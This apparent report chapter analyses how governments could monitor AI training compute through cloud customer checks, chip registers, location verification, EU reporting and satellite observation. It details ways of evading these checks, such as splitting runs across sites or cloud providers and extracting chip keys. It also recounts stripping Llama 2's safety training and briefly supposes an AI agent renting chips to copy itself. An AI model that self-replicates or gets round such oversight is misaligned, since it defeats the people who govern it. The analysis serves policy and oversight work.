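Specialized models may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, which 32 H100s could do in 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. The 2023 US executive order on AI allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. Heim and colleagues warn that restricting such small models would also restrict many harmless ones. To guard against engineered pathogens, governments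 would do better to control what people need to make them than to look for the computers used to design them.

### One training run in many places

A training run split between distant sites loses time whenever the sites exchange results. According to the table of connections, a 100-gigabit line between two data centers would add 60 days to Chinchilla's training. If each site adjusted its own copy of the model ten times before exchanging results, the delay would fall to six days. Over home connections, the delay would fall from 17 years to 12 days if the computers exchanged results once every 500 adjustments. It is unclear how much worse the model becomes when the copies diverge between exchanges.

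In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought it technically infeasible to spread training over very many small computers, but they expected better methods to make it easier to use several data centers. Rules that define a cluster by its building are the easiest to avoid this way. The executive order, for example, required companies to report a cluster above $10^{20}$ operations a second only if its chips were in a single data center. A company with two sites just below that size would not have had to report either cluster, although it would still have had to report a training run above $10^{26}$ operations.

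A register of individual chips, like Shavit's, works better when a job is split across separate sites. MIRI's broader definition of a cluster does too, though inspectors would first have to discover that the chips at those sites were working on the same job.

Splitting a training run across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer has to buy. To hide a run the size of Grok-3's in clusters of 16, a developer would need about 9,250 sites. Each would draw only about 20 kilowatts and attract no attention. But at MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost over $4.6 billion, and the developer would have to buy them through a short supply chain. A government that tracked chips from the factory could notice the purchases without finding any of the sites. Splitting works much better for a run the size of GPT-3's or for chips bought before anyone kept a register.

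If developers learned to use gaming cards, Shavit suggests finding data centers by other means or regulating the high-capacity switches that connect the cards. He also mentions fitting consumer chips with monitoring hardware. This would be consistent with his objection to policing personal computers only if governments limited this monitoring to cards gathered in large numbers.

### Finished models on small computers

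A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. That requires about 870 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, a cluster large enough to warrant inspection. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the finished model takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one gaming card. Epoch expects open models that run on personal computers to match today's best models in less than a year. That would make the use of such models harder to control, but it doesn't mean that people could train them at home.

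Users can also change a model cheaply once they have its weights. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. The modified model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. A chip register could not have prevented this, and enforcing a ban on modifying models would require the surveillance that Shavit rejects.

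He and Sastry's team therefore want governments to act before training ends. This makes sense when the developer keeps the model's weights secret and secure. For an open model, monitoring the training run helps only if someone tests the model and can delay its release.

Sastry and colleagues expect many AI abilities, including dangerous ones, to eventually become available on hardware that nobody governs, so they do not present monitoring as a permanent control. They want the owners of large clusters to develop defenses before these abilities spread. For example, a company whose new model was unusually good at finding flaws in software could help repair widely used programs before weaker computers could run an equivalent. A delay of several years would let engineers repair a great deal. But if the company publishes the model's weights immediately, attackers can start using it at the same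 time as the people making the repairs.

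## How can large pools of AI chips be monitored, and who does so now?

A government can track large AI clusters by questioning the cloud companies that rent out chips, keeping a register of chip owners, checking where the chips are, requiring reports from developers, or observing data centers from outside. Two of these methods were in regular use in late 2026. The European Union required developers to report their largest models, and researchers and an energy agency monitored data centers by satellite. The United States was considering a law on verifying chip locations, mainly to stop smuggling to China.

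### Identity checks by cloud companies

Most developers rent their chips, so a cloud company often knows more about a training run than any government does. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify their largest AI customers, as banks must identify theirs. The Future of Life Institute had asked for this in April 2023, and Microsoft had also suggested it. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities, so Chinese companies could rent chips they could not legally import.

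The checks would apply above a certain number of operations, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at first around the level used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies can estimate the number from the chip-hours they bill, without looking at a customer's code or data. For a threshold of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and H100s at their full rated speed, the limit in chip-hours would be

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 5.6 \text{ million}.$$

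A developer needs about 13.9 million chip-hours to train a model of GPT-4's size if the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is more realistic than full speed. A company that checked customers when they reached 5.6 million chip-hours would therefore do so well before the training run ended.

The customer would name its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or at least a quarter of it, and describe in general terms what it wanted the chips for. The cloud company would check these answers against government registries, keep watching for use that did not fit the description, and report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Most of the suggested warning signs concern export control, such as being on a US sanctions list or having strong ties to a country of concern. Another warning sign, a request for far more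 compute than the leading models of the day require, would be useful for AI safety because officials would hear about an unusually large training run before it started.

Egan and Heim preferred these checks to banning all Chinese customers. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip already shipped to China. They also wanted cloud companies to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, in case an AI agent tried to rent chips to run copies of itself.

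A customer could still lie about its plans. Training a model and serving it to users both take many chips. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing what a customer is doing. The way the customer wants its chips connected and its pattern of chip-hours give some indication, but neither is proof.

Customers could also stay under the limit by splitting their work among cloud companies. Some people similarly divided their cash between accounts or days after American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. A developer could train a model for a few weeks with one cloud company, then copy the partly trained model to another and continue there. Dividing a GPT-4-sized run equally among three companies would take 4.6 million chip-hours at each, below the limit of 5.6 million. Slow connections between the companies would hardly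 matter, because only one cluster would be working at a time. Cloud companies could catch this by comparing information about their customers, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing it.

The history of banking also suggests that a rule may achieve little if it isn't enforced. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Checks on AI customers should cost far less, since only a few customers would be above the limit.

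The largest gap in monitoring is at companies such as Google and Meta, which train models on their own chips. Egan and Heim suggested that these companies might keep equivalent records of their internal work, but each company would then be checking itself.

In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It had not finalized the rule when it left office a year later, and no general requirement of this kind seems to have taken effect since.

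### A register of chips and owners

A chip register would include the companies that cloud checks miss, because it would list owners whether or not they rented out their chips. Both Shavit and Sastry's team described one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, also proposed a register, to make it harder to smuggle chips to China. For that, officials need to know who should have a particular chip, so they can ask its last recorded owner what happened to it.

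For AI safety, a register would be most useful in combination with customer records. Suppose a cloud company has registered 100,000 H100s. Together they can supply at most

$$100{,}000 \times 8{,}760 = 876 \text{ million chip-hours a year}.$$

If the company's customers and its own staff used 600 million chip-hours, it would have to account for the other 276 million. This resembles the IAEA's bookkeeping for plutonium, except that chip-hours, unlike plutonium, disappear if nobody uses them. The company could therefore say that the chips were idle, and inspectors would need electricity records to test that answer.

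No government or international body appears to keep a general register of AI chips. The nearest substitute is Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership, which can show that a company probably has enough hardware for a large training run. Smuggling investigators need to know whether a particular chip has gone missing, and the estimates are not detailed enough for that.

### Checking where an exported chip is

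A register records where a chip should be. An inspector can check whether it is there by visiting, or a server can check by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a message.

The server has to be at a known location. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the time until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometers is at most

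$$d_{\max} = \frac{300 \times t}{2} = 150\,t.$$

If a data center in Malaysia has imported an H100 and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, because a signal there and back would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through optical fiber, in which light travels a third more slowly.

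An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one could mean smuggling or just a bad connection. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. Network equipment and the chip's own calculations could easily take that long. There are also two simple ways to defeat the check. A thief who extracts the chip's key can have another machine in Malaysia answer, and an owner can disconnect the chip, leaving officials to decide whether a missing reply counts as a violation.

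In December 2025, NVIDIA described software it had developed to let data-center owners monitor their GPUs. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Installing it is optional, and smugglers have no reason to do so.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of verification. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Shortly before the vote, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over NVIDIA chips that went to China.

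News reports disagreed about what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the House committee on China, says the Commerce Department would have to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea says the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The reports differ because the bill leaves the method open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a passage that requires a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, so a signal-based location check might become compulsory for every exported chip or never be used.

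Officials would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. They could accept precautions that companies already take, and could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Chip makers would also have to give the government credible information about diverted chips. The resulting list of suspected diversions would cover far less than a register of chips.

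Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, but preparing is harder here than in most inspections because auditors would be looking for chips that should be present. Removing evidence would not help a smuggler, who would have to bring the same chips back or forge their serial numbers. With a few weeks' notice, an owner could retrieve chips lent to someone nearby, but probably not chips sold to a company in China.

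The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. NVIDIA's software makes Foster's claim plausible for chips whose owners cooperate, but it doesn't show that tracking would work against a determined smuggler.

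In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators might include in the annual defense bill. Rehman expected the final text in December.

This export control bill covers chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries, so it would not affect a developer training a model of any size in the United States. For chips abroad, the check would show only their location, not what they were computing. The check could still become useful for AI safety if governments agreed to keep their chips at declared sites, since they would need to know whether any had left.

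### Reports from developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report certain models rather than their chips. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before using them, so they usually know beforehand that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission may learn of it during training.

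The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the criterion. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the equipment they run on.

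The notification does not have to list chips or data centers. Developers must keep technical documentation for the Commission, including the compute they used, the length of the training and the energy it consumed. The energy figure could serve as a check on the compute figure. A run of exactly $10^{25}$ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed takes about 289,000 H100-days. At the 1.25 kilowatts per H100 of the Amazon machine described earlier, the electricity used is

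$$289{,}000 \times 24 \times 1.25 \approx 8.7 \text{ million kilowatt-hours}.$$

If a developer reported just under $10^{25}$ FLOP of compute but 17 million kilowatt-hours of energy, the Commission would have reason to ask why. However, the Act lets a developer who doesn't know the energy figure estimate it from the compute, in which case the two figures would agree even if both were wrong.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers who break them. They apply to models offered on the EU market, so a developer that trained a model only for internal use, or sold it only outside the EU, might not have to report it. The Commission relies on developers to report honestly, although it can demand documents and access to a model. This is the only one of the five methods that a major government has made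 compulsory for AI safety.

The American reporting rule of October 2023 ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order in January 2025.

### Watching from outside

Satellite images of data centers are fairly cheap. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Some lower-resolution images are free.

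Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organization finds and measures the sites in its public database. Its researchers often begin with a news story or company announcement. In one case, they knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched pictures of the county for newly cleared land, found some large buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon data center in Indiana.

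From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch distinguishes the two by the data center's outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. If a building has trucks and loading bays around its edges but none of this equipment, it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for instance, the substation may be indoors because of the heat.

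The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use, since nearly all of their electricity turns into heat. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and size and the number of fans, and then calculates

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

IT power is the electricity used by the computers and the equipment connecting them. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook other equipment for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The method doesn't work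 on the standard Amazon data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Permits provide a second estimate. American companies usually need an air-quality permit for backup generators because they burn diesel, and the permit states the number of generators and their power. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147.

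### How many chips are in a 100-megawatt site?

Suppose an analyst has counted the fans at a site and estimated its IT power at 100 megawatts. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power that each installed chip accounts for. The Amazon machine's 1.25 kilowatts per H100 leave out storage and networking. Epoch adds 14 percent for other IT equipment, so

$$\text{chips} = \frac{100{,}000 \text{ kW}}{1.25 \text{ kW} \times 1.14} \approx 70{,}000.$$

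Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 70,000 H100s, that gives a range of 50,000 to 98,000, and the true number would fall outside that range in one case out of five. Epoch partly tuned its cooling model to the sites it used for comparison, so the error at other sites could be larger.

The analyst also needs to know whether the 100 megawatts include power for cooling, as a figure from a permit might. If so, the site could power fewer chips. Epoch assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power for large cloud companies and 1.4 times for most others, which would lower the estimate to about 58,000 or 50,000 H100s, respectively.

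Newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that in September 2026 the whole site had 237 megawatts of IT power and as much computing capacity as 199,000 H100s. It projects 395 megawatts and the capacity of 904,000 H100s for the third quarter of 2028. The table applies both ratios of computing capacity to power to a 100-megawatt site. The last column covers only the uncertainty about power.

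| Chips in the building | H100s or equivalents in 100 MW | Range |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 70,000 | 50,000 to 98,000 |
| Google's mix at Omaha, 2026 | 84,000 | 60,000 to 118,000 |
| Google's mix at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 229,000 | 163,000 to 320,000 |

An analyst who measures the power correctly but misjudges the age of the chips can be off by a factor of about three. To reduce this error, Epoch infers the type of chip from what the owner is thought to have bought shortly before the building opened.

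Such errors have little effect on the decision to inspect a large site. A site with 70,000 H100s could finish a training run of GPT-4's size in about eight days, and one with 50,000 would need about 12, so an inspectorate would want to visit either. But a developer could complete the same run in 90 days with 6,400 chips, or 9 percent of the larger site. An outside observer whose estimate may be wrong by 40 percent can't tell whether the owner has set aside that many for a secret project.

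In late 2024, Heim and his colleague Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images were of much use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images don't show chips but thinks they are good enough for broad estimates and for following construction. It compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis with the companies' announcements and found some discrepancies. The study's author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study isn't an independent test of Epoch's estimates, but its findings are a good reason not to rely on announcements alone. The federation suggests using satellites as one of several ways to verify future agreements on AI.

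### An energy agency counts AI data centers

Epoch estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Epoch may miss sites below 100 megawatts, and it often can't find out which AI company is renting a building or how much of it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization unconnected to the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA, also uses satellites. Its *World Energy Outlook* of 19 November 2026 covered 93 large data centers built for AI, which it calls "AI factories". Their estimated capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency expects their capacity to reach about 50 gigawatts when all of them are complete,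 Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. The agency also uses data on worldwide shipments of AI servers, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber.

The 17 gigawatts average about 180 megawatts per site, roughly 20 times what a developer would need to train another GPT-4 in 90 days. Data centers of all kinds have a total capacity of about 120 gigawatts worldwide, and most of the other 103 gigawatts are in buildings that these figures don't cover.

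The agency collects this information to forecast demand for electricity. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, so that power companies can build enough plants and lines. Governments can see from the published totals how fast AI data centers are growing, but not who is training a model or how large the model is.

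A grid operator could probably recognize an AI data center from rapid changes in its power use, which annual totals don't show. The IEA reports that the load in an AI data center repeatedly swings by more than half its rated capacity within a second, unlike the load in a conventional one. Recognizing a training run would be harder, because the agency attributes the swings to running finished models as well as training them. Data center operators are also installing batteries to smooth the swings, which would hide them from the grid operator. Some American sites are getting their own gas turbines, so the grid operator may see only part of their consumption. However, the turbines need air-quality permits and are visible in satellite images.

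### Who has what information

No international body seems to collect data on AI chips or training runs in order to make AI safer. The IEA's methods come closest, but it studies energy. The European Commission collects reports for safety reasons, but only on models and only under EU law. The UN's scientific panel cannot demand records. In the table, "coverage" means what the method covered in late 2026, or what it would cover if governments adopted it.

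| Method | Who uses it in late 2026 | Purpose | Coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies, for their own business; no general legal duty seems to exist | Export control and AI safety, as proposed | Customers renting enough chips for a frontier run | Developers with their own chips; runs split between companies |
| Chip register | Apparently no government; Epoch AI publishes estimates of ownership | Export control and AI safety, as proposed | All new AI chips, if their makers took part | Chips already sold; what the chips are doing |
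| Location checks | NVIDIA has developed optional software; Congress is considering a requirement | Export control | Chips that companies export or move abroad | Chips in the United States; stolen keys; what the chips are doing |
| Reports above $10^{25}$ FLOP | European Commission | AI safety | General-purpose models on the EU market | Models that companies use only internally; false reports |
| Satellites, permits and power use | Epoch AI and the IEA | Public research (Epoch AI); energy forecasts (IEA) | About 45 percent of AI computing capacity (Epoch AI); 93 large sites (IEA) | Small sites; type of chip; who uses the building and for what |
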